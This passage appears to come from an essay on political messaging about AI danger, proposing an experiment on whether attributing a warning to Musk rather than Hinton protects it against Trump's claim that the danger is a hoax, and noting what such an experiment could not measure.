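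Researchers could also show half of each group Trump's statement that the danger is a hoax. If it made Republicans much less worried, and by the same amount whether they had read Musk's warning or Hinton's, then Musk's standing on the right would give the warning no extra protection against Trump.

Even a perfect experiment would measure only the effect of adding Musk's name to a message now. It couldn't measure the effect of his 12 years of warnings, because people in the control group have heard them too.
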